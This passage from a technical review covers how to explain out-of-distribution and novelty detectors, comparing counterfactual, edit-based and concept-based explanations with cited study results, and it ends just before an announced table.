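Someone who edits a watermark out of a photograph to test a novelty detector must already suspect that the watermark matters. A counterfactual generator instead searches for an edit that makes the detector accept the input. Most published generators usually find one, but fewer studies have measured whether the edited input looks normal by any other standard, or whether the edit removes what made the original novel.

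### Why ordinary counterfactuals can remain out-of-distribution

Researchers designed most counterfactual methods to change a classifier's label. Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2023), in *Two-step counterfactual generation for OOD examples*, describe a typical one, which looks for a new input x′ that minimises

(q(x′) − 1)² + λ‖x′ − x‖₁

Here q is the classifier's probability for the desired class, and the second term adds up the changes to all the features. The formula does not measure whether x′ resembles the training data. A classifier can be confident about inputs unlike any in its training set, so the search can end at a point that has the desired label but that a detector would still flag. *Counterfactual generation for Out-of-Distribution data* (2026), the later version of this work, gives this failure as the reason for developing a different method.

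In *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021) found signs of the problem even for familiar inputs. They generated counterfactuals for handwritten digits that a network had misclassified, then checked the counterfactuals with a trust score, which divides an image's distance to the nearest other class by its distance to the predicted class. A score below 1 means the image is closer to another class than to the predicted one.

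A method much like the formula above produced images that had almost the same trust scores as the misclassified originals and often looked identical to them. A more elaborate method, guided by an autoencoder and typical examples of the desired class, produced blurry digits with an average trust score of 0.98. The simplest method, retrieving the nearest training image from the desired class, gave results that the network classified much more consistently when some of its units were randomly switched off. A retrieved image is always realistic, but it can differ from the original in many ways unrelated to the decision.

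### Changing one kind of feature at a time

Keshtmand and colleagues designed their own method to explain the detector's decision. It distinguishes features that identify the class, such as the object in a photograph, from features that don't, such as the background. In their terms, a near-OOD input has a familiar background but an unfamiliar object, while in a far-OOD input both are unfamiliar. Their example is a shape classifier trained on red triangles and blue circles. A purple hexagon is far-OOD. Changing its colour to blue makes it near-OOD, and then changing its shape to a circle makes it familiar.

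The example also shows that the distinction can be hard to draw. Every triangle in this training set is red and every circle is blue, so colour identifies the class as well as shape does. A procedure that sorts features by how well they predict the class would put colour on the wrong side, and the method uses a procedure of this kind:

1. Principal component analysis rewrites each training record as a set of components, each a weighted sum of the original measurements.
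2. A search divides the components into a group that predicts the class well and a group that predicts it poorly.
3. The program fits a density to each group, p_d for the class-relevant components and p_n for the others.
4. It changes the flagged input to minimise −log p_n, then changes it again to minimise −log p_d. The two steps can also run in the opposite order.

In a two-dimensional test, the familiar classes were centred on (3, 0) and (−3, 0), with a variance of 0.5 in each direction. The search moved a novel point at (0, 2) down and then sideways to the centre of one class. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is 26 at the start, 18 at (0, 0) and 0 at (3, 0), so both the vertical and horizontal positions contributed to the novelty, and the horizontal position contributed more. The order of the steps matters if the search stops as soon as the detector accepts the point.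 Moving sideways first leads to (3, 2), where the squared distance is 8. This is already below 9.21, the threshold used for the thermometers, so the explanation would leave out the vertical position.

On real records the steps are harder to interpret, because each component mixes several measurements. For the two thermometers, the components are the sum and the difference of the readings. Correcting only the difference turns (2, 0) into (1, 1), which changes both readings.

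Keshtmand and colleagues compared their method with three ordinary counterfactual methods on five tabular datasets. They measured how well a novelty score separated the counterfactuals from real records, and the table gives this as AUROC in percent.

| Dataset | Both steps | Class-irrelevant step only | Class-relevant step only | Lowest of three ordinary methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 86.0 | 99.8 | 92.0 | 99.4 |
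| Diabetes | 5.2 | 34.4 | 16.2 | 36.4 |
| Heart | 38.2 | 40.4 | 35.0 | 38.4 |
| Thyroid | 31.2 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 68.6 |
| Cardio | 91.8 | 86.8 | 89.6 | 89.8 |

The paper treats lower values as better, and by that standard the two-step method does clearly better on Wine, Diabetes and Thyroid. But a value of 5.2% means that a counterfactual looks more typical than a real record about 95% of the time, as one would expect from a search that moves toward the densest part of the data. On Wine and Cardio, the counterfactuals remain easy to distinguish from real records, so many of them may still be OOD.

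The comparison also favours the two-step method, because realism is measured using the densities that its search optimises, while the ordinary methods search for a change of class. The results on the size of the changes are less circular, since the two-step method made smaller total changes than all three competitors on four of the five datasets, although its formula does not penalise large ones. The 2026 version adds experiments on images and reports that its explanations were better than those of existing methods, both in measurements and on inspection.

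### Shape or colour

In *Reimagining Anomalies*, Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024) trained a network to generate several counterfactuals for the same image. Their clearest example uses handwritten digits in seven colours. All red digits are normal, and so is a 1 in any colour. A green 7 is anomalous because it is neither red nor a 1. The heatmap built into the FCDD detector highlighted the 7's horizontal bar, which distinguishes it from a 1. The counterfactual generator produced two alternatives, a green 1 and a red 7.

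The digit's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so even a heatmap that covered the whole seven could hardly show which of them had mattered. However, the comparison changes both the explanation method and the detector, because FCDD is itself a detector and the counterfactuals explain other detectors. FCDD's score may simply have depended less on colour.

The generator G(x, α, k) takes an image x, a target anomaly score α between 0 and 1, and a number k that selects one of several kinds of change. Setting α to 0 requests a normal version. Training minimises a weighted sum:

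λ₁L_real + λ₂L_score + λ₃(L_same + L_back) + λ₄L_kind

- **L_real** is high when a second network, which trains against the generator, can tell its images from real ones.
- **L_score** is high when the detector's score for the new image differs from α.
- **L_same** is the pixel change that the generator makes when the image already has the target score and needs no change.
- **L_back** is the pixel difference that remains after the generator turns the counterfactual back into the original anomaly.
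- **L_kind** is high when a third network cannot tell which k produced the change.

The last term keeps the alternatives distinct. For coloured digits, the third network identified k correctly 98% to 99% of the time, depending on the detector. But that network trains with the generator to make k recognisable, so its accuracy does not show that the kinds of change are separate reasons for the anomaly. In an experiment where photographs of ships were normal, the alternatives differed mainly in their backgrounds, and neither background explains why the original object was not a ship.

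The detectors accepted most of the counterfactuals as normal. On coloured digits, the AUROC between counterfactuals and normal images was 56% for two detectors that had learned from example anomalies and 62% for one that had not. On photographs with a single normal class, it was between 48% and 55%. On plain digits, it was between 72% and 81%, which means that many counterfactuals still received higher anomaly scores than normal digits. Liznerski and colleagues suggest that there are too few ways for a plain digit to be normal, and that requiring varied counterfactuals pushes some of them too far from normal.

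### Searches built around the detector

For tabular data, a counterfactual search can use the detector's own formula. *DCFO* (Amico, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) does this for the local outlier factor, a popular score that compares the density of data around a record with the density around its neighbours. A score near 1 is normal. A common threshold is 1.5, where the neighbours' average density is one and a half times the record's own.

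This score can jump when a record moves far enough that its neighbours change, and methods that follow the gradient fail at such jumps. DCFO therefore divides the space into regions in which the record's neighbours, and the neighbours of those neighbours, stay the same. Within a region the score varies smoothly, so DCFO can search for the closest acceptable point. If that point is in another region, where the formula no longer holds, DCFO starts again from there. In one example with a threshold of 1.10, an outlier with a score of 1.89 moved first to a point with a score of 1.11 and then to one with a score of exactly 1.10.

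Across 50 datasets, DCFO found an accepted counterfactual for every outlier. A general-purpose search found one for 84% of outliers on average, and moving the outlier to the nearest normal record worked for 88%. DCFO's changes were also much smaller. On diabetes records, the average distance was 0.29, compared with 2.2 for the nearest normal record. Users can forbid changes to features such as age, but DCFO then found a counterfactual for only 87% of outliers.

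Sulem, Donini and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Counterfactual Explanations for Anomaly Detection in Time Series*, change a stretch of ten readings that contains the anomaly. Their search lowers the detector's score while penalising large changes and sharp jumps between successive readings. It keeps up to 100 versions that the detector accepts, and a chart shows them all, coloured by score. An engineer can see how far a spike in the readings must shrink before the detector accepts it. On single-channel series, this search and a variant that blurs the readings found at least one counterfactual for 71% to 97% of anomalies.

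Their other approach ignores the anomalous readings and uses a forecasting model to continue the series from the earlier ones. The program keeps the continuations that the detector accepts. These show what the detector would have accepted at that moment, but they need not resemble what happened.

### Accepted without looking normal

A detector's acceptance is weak evidence that an image looks normal, as Pohland and Tomlin (2025) show in *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*. They studied a competency score that multiplies a classifier's highest probability by the probability that the image is in-distribution, which is estimated from an autoencoder's reconstruction error. They tried five ways of raising the score on simulated images of the moon and on German speed-limit signs.

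The table shows the share of counterfactuals that reached a high competency score, the visible change from the original, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID). Each cell gives the value for the moon first, then the value for the signs. The FID measures how much a set of images differs from real ones, using features from a separate image network, and lower is better. The flagged originals had an FID of 10.8 for the moon and 29.8 for the signs.

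| Method | Accepted (%) | Visible change | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the pixels, limiting visible change | 80.0, 98.3 | 0.02, 0.01 | 12.4, 83.6 |
| Adjust the pixels, limiting change in the classifier's features | 81.3, 95.8 | 0.13, 0.02 | 11.0, 80.1 |
| Reconstruct the image with the autoencoder | 88.7, 74.7 | 0.59, 0.49 | 2.6, 8.7 |
| Adjust the autoencoder's compressed code | 98.3, 100.0 | 0.59, 0.47 | 2.6, 8.5 |
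| Reconstruct the nearest familiar image | 99.5, 91.3 | 0.60, 0.53 | 2.5, 9.2 |

Adjusting the pixels of the speed-limit signs almost always raised the score enough to reverse the decision, with hardly any visible change. But as measured by FID, the results were much less like real signs than the flagged originals were. These are the adversarial changes expected from the thermometer example. The autoencoder methods gave far more realistic results, partly because an autoencoder trained on normal images can produce little except similar images.

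The photographs in Liznerski and colleagues' study show a similar gap. The detectors' scores barely distinguished the counterfactuals from normal images, but the counterfactuals' FID was 16% higher than the anomalies' for the most accurate detector and three times as high for another. When the researchers trained new detectors with counterfactuals in place of the normal photographs, the AUROC fell from 96% to 59%. The results were better for coloured digits, where the counterfactuals' FID was 44% lower than the anomalies' and the AUROC fell from 97% to 81%. The convincing example of the green seven therefore comes from a relatively favourable dataset.

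For time series, Sulem and colleagues used the forecasting model to estimate how probable each counterfactual was. They compared their methods with a naive one that mixes the anomalous readings with the last normal value. In all four tests on single-channel series, the free search produced more probable counterfactuals than the naive method. The blurring variant produced less probable ones than the naive method in three tests. The model's own forecasts scored best, but that comparison is circular because the same model generated and scored them.

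Amico and colleagues have no such second check. They propose making counterfactuals more plausible by requiring a lower local outlier factor, for example 1.25 instead of 1.5. But the factor measures how isolated a record is relative to its neighbours, so a record in a nearly empty region can score close to 1 if its neighbours are equally isolated. A low score therefore does not guarantee that many similar records exist.

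### Comparing the edit with a known cause

A realistic counterfactual can still change something other than the cause of the novelty decision. Pohland and Tomlin could check for this because they had introduced the causes themselves. For each dataset, they made 100 images with each of six problems: an unfamiliar object, altered brightness, altered contrast, altered saturation, noise and pixelation. The unfamiliar objects were astronauts and buildings in the lunar images, and a 20 km/h limit in the sign images. In the examples they show, the autoencoder methods often removed the astronaut, corrected the exposure or replaced the unfamiliar digit with a familiar one.

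For a numerical test, they gave the images to Llama 3.2, a language model that accepts pictures, and judged by hand whether it named the true cause. With only the flagged image, it was right 19% of the time on both datasets. Always naming pixelation would have scored 17%. With a counterfactual beside the original, it was right for 35% to 37% of the moon images and 29% to 31% of the signs.

Most of the improvement was on noisy images. With autoencoder reconstructions, correct answers rose from 6% to 73% for noisy moon images and from 10% to 74% for noisy sign images. These gains account for 67 of the net gain of 95 correct answers on moon images and 64 of the 71 on sign images. Accuracy on the unfamiliar 20 km/h sign, the one clear example of a new class, was 2% without a counterfactual and at most 1% with one.

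After Pohland and Tomlin trained the language model on images paired with correct explanations, it named the cause of 98% of the moon problems from the flagged image alone, and it did slightly worse when also given a counterfactual. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of what lowered the competency score. A counterfactual that looks right is also weak evidence, because an autoencoder trained on empty moonscapes will tend to remove an astronaut and smooth away noise in the same reconstruction, even if only one of them affected the score.

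Sulem and colleagues used 38-channel records from computer servers, with the anomalous channels labelled, to test versions of their counterfactual search that change as few channels as possible. With one detector, 61% to 68% of the changed channels were labelled anomalous, but the searches changed only 7% to 28% of the labelled channels. A counterfactual needs to change only enough channels for the detector to classify the record as normal, so this low coverage is not in itself a fault. With the other detector, only 20% to 22% of the changed channels were labelled anomalous. Either the search chose the wrong channels or that detector responded to channels that weren't labelled.

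Liznerski and colleagues provide better evidence that counterfactuals can reflect the detector, using a classifier they biased on purpose. They trained it to separate normal coloured digits from blue anomalies only. Its AUROC on anomalies of all colours was 75%, compared with 98% for a detector trained on a broad set of examples. The generator for the biased classifier turned a blue zero into something roughly normal, but not a cyan five or a yellow eight. This fits a classifier that had learned to treat blue as the anomaly, because it would already give the other colours low anomaly scores, leaving the generator little to change.

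The finding is based on a few pictures, and a badly trained generator could also fail on the cyan five. The main result about shape and colour is also based on examples. Because the rule that defines a normal digit is known exactly, the researchers could have counted how many counterfactuals changed only the colour or only the shape. For one detector, they report that some counterfactuals changed both when changing one would have been enough.

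### Counterfactual distance as a novelty score

Instead of explaining a finished decision, *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* builds the decision from counterfactuals. The method takes the features z of an input from the network's last hidden layer and finds a counterfactual c_y for every class y other than the predicted one. It then computes

D(x) = average over y of ‖c_y − z‖ / ‖z − μ‖

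where μ is the mean of the training features. A low D leads to a flag, on the assumption that novel inputs lie closer to the boundaries between classes. In the simpler version, c_y is the nearest training image of class y. A refinement copies only some of that image's feature values into z, which gives a closer counterfactual.

The detector's AUROC was 93.5% on CIFAR-10, 97.05% on CIFAR-100 and 92.55% on ImageNet-200, a selection of 200 ImageNet classes. The best of eight other detectors reached 93.4%, 82.9% and 90.2%.

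The program explains a decision by showing the nearest training images from the predicted class and from other classes. In one case study, a network trained on the digits 0 to 5 labelled an 8 as a 3. The retrieved 3s looked quite different from the 8, and the nearest 2s were closer to it. In another, the network labelled an oddly written 5 as a 0, but the nearest images were 5s, which revealed the correct label. According to the paper, such cases only illustrate the explanations and do not measure their value.

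These counterfactuals are realistic by construction, but they change the class label, and the search is not designed to change the novelty flag. Someone who sees that no retrieved image resembles the 8 may also misread the score and conclude that the detector flags inputs far from everything familiar. But in the formula, longer distances to other classes raise D and make an input look more familiar, unless the distance to the mean also grows.

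If an input's features are extremely far from those of every training image, its distance to any one of them is about the same as its distance to their mean, so D approaches 1 in the simpler version. In that version, familiar CIFAR-10 images averaged 0.32 and unfamiliar house numbers averaged 0.19, so the extremely distant input would count as familiar. The good test results suggest that such features were rare in the benchmarks.

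### When no normal input is close

A counterfactual is most useful when it keeps much of the original image. In one of Liznerski and colleagues' examples, speed-limit signs were normal and the anomaly was a sign marking the end of an 80 km/h limit. The counterfactual was an ordinary 80 km/h sign, so the difference between the two images isolates what marks the end of the limit. A counterfactual that removes an astronaut from a moonscape is similarly clear.

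Suppose a detector trained on animals and vehicles flags a house number. The nearest normal image might be a white truck, which shares almost nothing with the original. The detector would have accepted the truck in place of any flagged image, so the truck does not explain why the detector flagged this one. Liznerski and colleagues found that when ships were the normal class, the counterfactuals for other objects kept the object's colour and changed most of the rest. Such counterfactuals mainly show what a normal image looks like.

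Asking for the smallest change doesn't help much here, because many normal images may be about equally far from the input. The purple hexagon could become a red triangle as easily as a blue circle. The input is also unlike the generator's training data, so some of the changes may be generator errors. Liznerski and colleagues trained their generator on example anomalies as well as normal images, but this helps only if the new anomaly resembles those examples.

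Keshtmand and colleagues' intermediate step partly solves this problem, because the explanation doesn't have to reach a familiar input. Turning the purple hexagon into a blue one shows that its colour was unusual without changing its shape. This works because a hexagon has a colour and a shape, as circles and triangles do. It doesn't work for a house number, which contains no animal or vehicle that could stay in place while the background changes.

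For such inputs, a program could report that no small, plausible change would make the image familiar. That would tell the doctor that the picture is probably a different kind of image, rather than a lesion photograph with a blemish. But a failed search may show only that the search method was weak. On tables of data, one method designed for outliers found counterfactuals for 38% of them on average, while DCFO found one in every case.

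## Experiments that alter inputs to find what detectors respond to

Researchers can also change one property of an image themselves, rather than let a counterfactual generator choose the edit, and measure how the novelty score changes. This result describes the detector's behavior and does not depend on any explanation method. If erasing a stroke of ink does not change the score, an explanation that attributes the flag to the ink is probably wrong, even if it looks sensible.

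### Rulers removed by hand

The most direct edit removes the suspected cause. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) edited 478 medical images, either skin photographs with rulers or ultrasound scans with annotations, by covering each artefact with pixels from elsewhere in the same image. They avoided generative models because a generated patch might add a new artefact. The classifiers had been trained only on images without these artefacts.

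Comparing images with and without an unfamiliar artefact showed that the artefact can raise a classifier's confidence, whereas detectors that use softmax confidence rely on it falling. With one network, softmax confidence detected rulers with an AUROC of 49.3%, no better than chance, while Mahalanobis distance reached 76.9%. When a ruler raises the classifier's confidence, it lowers the softmax novelty score, so the ruler cannot be the reason the detector flagged the image.

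Mahalanobis distance was worse than softmax confidence at catching wrong diagnoses. On the ultrasound scans, it separated correct from incorrect diagnoses with an AUROC of 52.7%, compared with 66.3% for softmax confidence. Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore recommend using both detectors in turn. The doctor would then also need to know which detector flagged a scan.

### Red ink and black ink

In their later study, the source of the purple-ink example, Anthony and colleagues examined whether an artefact's colour affects detection. They found that detectors did better on small, hard-to-detect artefacts when these resembled the part of the image that the classifier needs for its task, contrary to the usual assumption that artefacts are easier to detect the less they resemble the training data. They called this the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after a psychology experiment in which people counting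 passes between basketball players in white often missed a person in a black gorilla suit.

The researchers tested 40 detectors in 3,795 configurations on seven benchmarks, using three network designs. The classifiers diagnosed skin lesions, recognised enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, or identified defects in metal nuts and pills. They labelled 11,355 images by artefact colour and compared each colour with the average colour of the relevant region. The average lesion was reddish brown, so red ink counted as similar and green, purple and black ink as dissimilar.

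With Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC for red ink was "31.5% higher" than for black. The paper does not say whether this is a relative difference or a difference in percentage points. Its tables give 77.0% for red ink and 63.6% for the three dissimilar colours together. The AUROC for black ink would therefore be about 59% if the difference is relative, or about 46%, which is below chance, if it is in percentage points.

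Only 22 images had red ink alone, the same number as for green. A significance test across 25 trained networks gave a very small p-value for the difference between red and green. The difference is therefore unlikely to be an accident of training, but the test does not show that another 22 red strokes would give the same result.

Anthony and colleagues ran a better test using colour charts, the reference patches that appear beside some lesions. Because photographs with red charts might be unusual for other reasons, the researchers recoloured red, orange and yellow charts black and gave the other charts the average colour of a lesion, keeping the texture in both cases. The table shows AUROC in percent before and after recolouring. "Nearest neighbours" measures the distance to the closest training features, and "feature norm" uses the size of the feature vector.

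| Detector | Red, orange and yellow charts: original, black | Other charts: original, lesion-coloured |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.7, 93.8 | 95.4, 96.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 91.3, 85.9 | 90.6, 89.0 |
| Feature norm | 62.4, 46.5 | 58.1, 61.5 |
| Softmax confidence | 57.5, 55.3 | 55.4, 61.7 |
| GAIA-A | 50.6, 46.7 | 47.7, 50.5 |

Turning charts black made them harder for all five detectors to detect, and giving them the colour of a lesion made them easier for four. The rest of the photograph stayed the same, so dataset bias cannot explain the pattern. But the changes for Mahalanobis distance were at most three points, far smaller than the gap for ink. Nobody recoloured the ink, so colour may account for only part of that gap.

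The industrial results are weaker. The metal-nut benchmark had eight images with black ink and eight with blue, and the two inks were almost equally far from the metal's colour, at 45.1 and 40.9 on the study's scale. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about which ink counts as similar.

### Hearts made darker

In the chest X-ray experiment, Anthony and colleagues changed the training images instead of the artefact. They trained one set of classifiers on ordinary X-rays, where enlarged hearts appear as bright regions, and another on copies with the brightness of the heart cut to a third. They then added squares of varying brightness, each covering 1% of the image, and tried to detect them with Mahalanobis distance.

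For classifiers trained on ordinary hearts, AUROC was on average 6.3% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. When the hearts were darkened, AUROC was instead 4.3% lower for the brightest squares. The reversal is the study's strongest evidence, because the same square became easier or harder to detect depending on how the hearts in the training images looked. If detection depended only on how unusual a pixel's brightness was, darkening the hearts should have made dark squares harder to detect.

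It is less certain that the classifier's attention produces the effect. Darkening the heart changes what the classifier needs for its task, but also a large part of every training image. Training two classifiers on the same X-rays for different tasks would separate these two explanations. For the skin images, the researchers checked that the classifier concentrated on the lesion by applying seven attribution methods to only three photographs, which is weak evidence given how attribution maps behave elsewhere.

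### Why a conspicuous colour can get a low score

When the artefact's colour was dissimilar, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points for detectors that use hidden layers and by 1.5 points for detectors that use the classifier's output or the layer just before it. For some of the second group, AUROC could not fall much further, since softmax confidence detected the charts only slightly better than chance.

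To look for the cause, Anthony and colleagues divided the hidden features of the training data into principal components and measured how well each component separated similar from dissimilar artefacts. Components with more variance tended to separate them better, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Mahalanobis distance gives these components less weight, so it may discount a large change of colour.

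The two-thermometer example shows how this can happen. The pair (2, 2) is further from the mean in a straight line than (2, 0), but it scores only 4.2, compared with 21.05 for (2, 0), because familiar readings vary most in the direction where both rise together.

To reduce the effect, the researchers identified the five components that best separated the colours of the charts, deleted them from the features and tested the detectors on ink. For Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC rose from 63.6% to 75.8% on dissimilar ink and stayed at about 77% on red ink. For the feature norm, the AUROC on dissimilar ink rose from 52.9% to 74.5%. However, the results depended on the detector and the number of components deleted. Another detector got worse on both kinds of ink, and deleting ten components instead of five cut the Mahalanobis AUROC to 53.7% on red ink and 59.4% on dissimilar ink. Randomly varying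 the colours of the training images was even less reliable, and the strong version lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

Deleting the five components improved detection, which supports the idea that these directions matter but doesn't fit neatly with the proposed reason. If the detector was giving too little weight to evidence of ink in those directions, deleting them would remove that evidence. Deleting directions can never increase a Mahalanobis distance, so detection can improve only if the scores of ordinary images fall more than those of inked ones. This suggests that the five directions mostly added noise.

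An experiment by Li and colleagues supports the original explanation better. They gradually replaced the covariance matrix in a Mahalanobis-type score with a matrix that treats all directions alike, which gives the high-variance directions more weight. Detection of new classes improved steadily, even as the model's fit to the training features worsened. The images and the kind of shift differed, so each account could be right in its own setting.

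### Explanations that look wrong to a person

A doctor would first notice a black line across a lesion, but the line may add little to the novelty score. A faithful heatmap would then leave the line almost blank, and the doctor might conclude that the explanation had failed. A heatmap that highlighted the line would be more convincing, even though it would explain the score less accurately.

A known-cause test that used the ink as its annotation would also penalize the faithful heatmap. An AUROC for black ink averages over hundreds of photographs, so it cannot show how the ink affected the detector's score in any one of them, and some black strokes may raise the score a great deal. To test one photograph, the researcher would have to paint out the line, as Anthony and Kamnitsas did with rulers, and recompute the score.

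The same applies to accepted images. Black ink lowered the classifiers' accuracy by about 9 points, but if the detector accepts a photograph with an obvious black line, the doctor may assume the line is harmless.

### New classes or superficial changes

Ink is a change of conditions, but many detectors are meant to find new classes, and their benchmarks often mix the two kinds of shift. If the familiar photographs come from one collection and the new classes from another, a detector can do well by recognising the collection. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) is designed to prevent this. Its 31,807 images of 637 new classes come from the larger archive that also supplied ImageNet's thousand classes. It excludes doubtful cases such as violas, which people easily mistake for the familiar class of violins.

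The study tested nine detectors on 13 networks. The table gives the AUROC in percent for distinguishing images of new classes from three kinds of images of familiar classes: ordinary photographs, photographs with corruption such as blur or noise, and sketches.

| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 79.8 | 55.5 | 46.4 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
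| Mahalanobis distance | 64.8 | 43.6 | 30.7 |

Mahalanobis distance rates a sketch of a familiar object as more novel than a photograph of an unknown one about 69% of the time. This could be because sketches are further from the training images than the new classes are. To check, Yang and colleagues took another set of familiar objects in unfamiliar styles and used a separate network to match them with new-class images at similar distances from the training data. Energy and two newer detectors still responded more strongly to the change of style than to the new classes.

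One experiment zoomed in on the ostrich in a single photograph. The classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence. Before the zoom, three newer detectors had rated the photograph as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images. Afterwards, the figure fell to 84% for the energy detector and about 61% for the other two. One photograph proves little by itself, but the result agrees with the larger comparisons.

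Some of this sensitivity does not come from training. Yang and colleagues applied seven detectors to networks with random weights, for which no image is more familiar than another. As expected, the detectors did no better than chance at identifying images from new classes. But they rated blurred photographs as more novel than ordinary ones, and noisy photographs as less novel. Even a faithful explanation that attributes a high score to blur may therefore describe how the network processes any image, rather than how this image differs from the training data.

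The choice of benchmark can also make new methods look like more of an improvement than they are. One newer detector beat softmax confidence by 5.5 points on a popular test with images from another source, but was 0.3 points worse on ImageNet-OOD. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) cites a similar finding for systems that locate objects in images, where one method's advantage largely disappeared when the known and unknown objects came from the same dataset.

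### Flags caused by something missing

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that detectors built on classifiers respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A photograph of an unknown animal would then get a high out-of-distribution score because it does not strongly activate the features of known animals.

Heatmaps are poorly suited to showing that an image scored high because it lacks familiar features, since no pixel contains a missing feature. A map can highlight an animal in the image, but the viewer will take this to mean that something about the animal is strange, when the score reflects the absence of familiar features. Replacing the animal with an equally unrecognisable object would test this explanation, because the score should stay high if absence is the cause.

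The hypothesis also predicts that detectors can miss an image that contains a strange object but keeps all its familiar features, because its score can stay low. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) reports that anomaly detectors consistently miss such images, and reduces these misses by adding a measure of what the familiar features leave unexplained. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, suggest that information is lost because a classifier learns small weights during training that suppress features it does not need to tell its own classes apart. Their detector improves on earlier ones by using the features from before and after this suppression.

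*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap" in which classifiers confidently mistake new classes for similar known ones. This is compatible with the finding that resemblance helped to reveal ink, because an unknown bird can share most of the features of a known bird, whereas a red ink stroke shares little with a lesion except its colour.

### Detectors that answer a different question

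Li and colleagues argue that a better formula could not repair these faults. A classifier learns what separates its own classes, but its training does not require it to learn what separates them from everything else. To estimate how much information is missing, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images, although a real detector never has novel images to train on. The linear classifier still could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. Even with features from the largest network, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC fell more than 5% short of perfect. They call this error irreducible, but it is a limit for linear classifiers, and a more flexible method might find more information in the same features.

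Detectors also fail to make full use of the information available to them. When Li and colleagues used the novel images to choose the most useful principal components, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But components chosen for one set of novel images made detection worse on others. The effect of deleting colour-sensitive components did carry over from charts to ink, perhaps because colour mattered in both.

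Scores based on logits had an average FPR95 above 60% across 14 ImageNet models, meaning they accepted more than 60% of novel images when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. They could not distinguish images of striped textures from familiar photographs at all. Detection was even worse for a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with FPR95 above 92% on two unfamiliar datasets.

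The usual remedies helped only in part. One adds a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers in the extra class. It flagged bottles and cans as novel, because they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Another remedy trains the classifier to be uncertain about a broad set of outside images. This improved detection of most new classes but cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes under changed conditions.

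In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found that the best detector depends on how tightly a network's features cluster by class, and that measurements of this clustering can predict a good shortlist of detectors without any novel data. Compared with always using the strongest single detector, choosing from the shortlist on a new network design closed 55% to 80% of the performance gap to the best available one. These measurements can help engineers choose a detector, but a better choice cannot restore information that the features lack.

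Researchers also disagree about what detectors should flag. Li and colleagues think that classifiers should often cope with images that are noisy or come from a new hospital's scanner, instead of rejecting them. Anthony and colleagues argue against this general view because some changes hide or distort the evidence needed for a diagnosis, and a correct answer on such an image may be luck. In one set of results they present, diagnostic accuracy was 90.8% on familiar images and 74.3% on out-of-distribution ones. When accuracy drops this much, flagging a superficial change is reasonable, and "the ink is new" is a useful explanation if the detector responded to the ink.

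### Properties that nobody varied

Each of these experiments began with a guess about what might affect the detector. Anthony and colleagues varied colour and brightness because they could do so without changing an artefact's shape or texture. Their results do not show whether a detector responds to the width of a stroke, its position or the sharpness of its edges. An edit can also change more than the experimenter intended. Turning a red chart black alters its contrast with the surrounding skin, and zooming in on an ostrich enlarges the bird but also removes background.

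Generated counterfactuals and attributions can suggest what to vary. For example, an attribution suggested the change that Kauffmann and colleagues tested by smoothing their photographs. The colour effect in the skin images would have been easy to miss if the evaluation had pooled all the images with a single ink colour. It would have reported a Mahalanobis AUROC of about 64% and hidden the different result for red ink, because 1,481 of these images had purple ink and 839 had black, but only 22 had green and 22 had red.

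## Comparisons with explanations by concepts and by examples

Heatmaps may explain novelty badly because pixels are the wrong units for describing it. The colour and shape of a green seven occupy the same pixels, and a missing feature occupies none. An explanation by concepts describes an image using properties such as "fur" or "ink", and an explanation by examples compares it with familiar images. If pixels were the only problem, both kinds of explanation should work well, even if they were designed for classifiers.

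A concept that fully explains a classifier's decision can leave most of an input's novelty score unexplained. Suppose a classifier uses the sum of the two thermometer readings to decide whether the room is warm or cold. "Overall warmth" then explains the classifier perfectly. The most typical pair with the same sum as (2, 0) is (1, 1), so rebuilding the input from this concept alone gives (1, 1). The classifier's decision stays the same, but the novelty score falls from 21.05 to 1.05. The other 20 points come from a second concept, the difference between the readings. Naming that concept also removes the need to divide the 20 points between the two readings.

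### How much detection survives

Choi and colleagues ran this kind of test on five real detectors. Their classifier was Inception-V3, a convolutional network, which recognised the 50 kinds of animal in a collection called Animals with Attributes with 92.1% accuracy. The novel images included scenes from a collection called Places365. The test has four steps:

1. Learn up to 100 directions in one of the classifier's last hidden layers. Each direction is a concept vector.
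2. For each patch of a new image, measure how far its activations point in each direction. These are the concept scores.
3. Use a small neural network g to rebuild the layer's activations from the concept scores alone.
4. Run the rest of the classifier, and the detector, on the rebuilt activations.

Detection completeness is the share of the detector's performance above chance that survives with the best possible g:

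η = (AUROC on rebuilt activations − 0.5) / (AUROC on original activations − 0.5)

A value of 1 means the concepts preserve all of the detector's ability to separate familiar from novel images, and 0 means they preserve none. Classification completeness is the same ratio calculated for classification accuracy, where chance accuracy is 2%.

The researchers compared two ways of learning concepts. An earlier method rewards concepts that preserve the correct class. Their own method also penalises differences between the original and rebuilt activations and between the original and rebuilt novelty scores, and it rewards concepts whose scores differ clearly between accepted and flagged images. The table shows detection completeness for three of the detectors on Places365 and a collection of textures.

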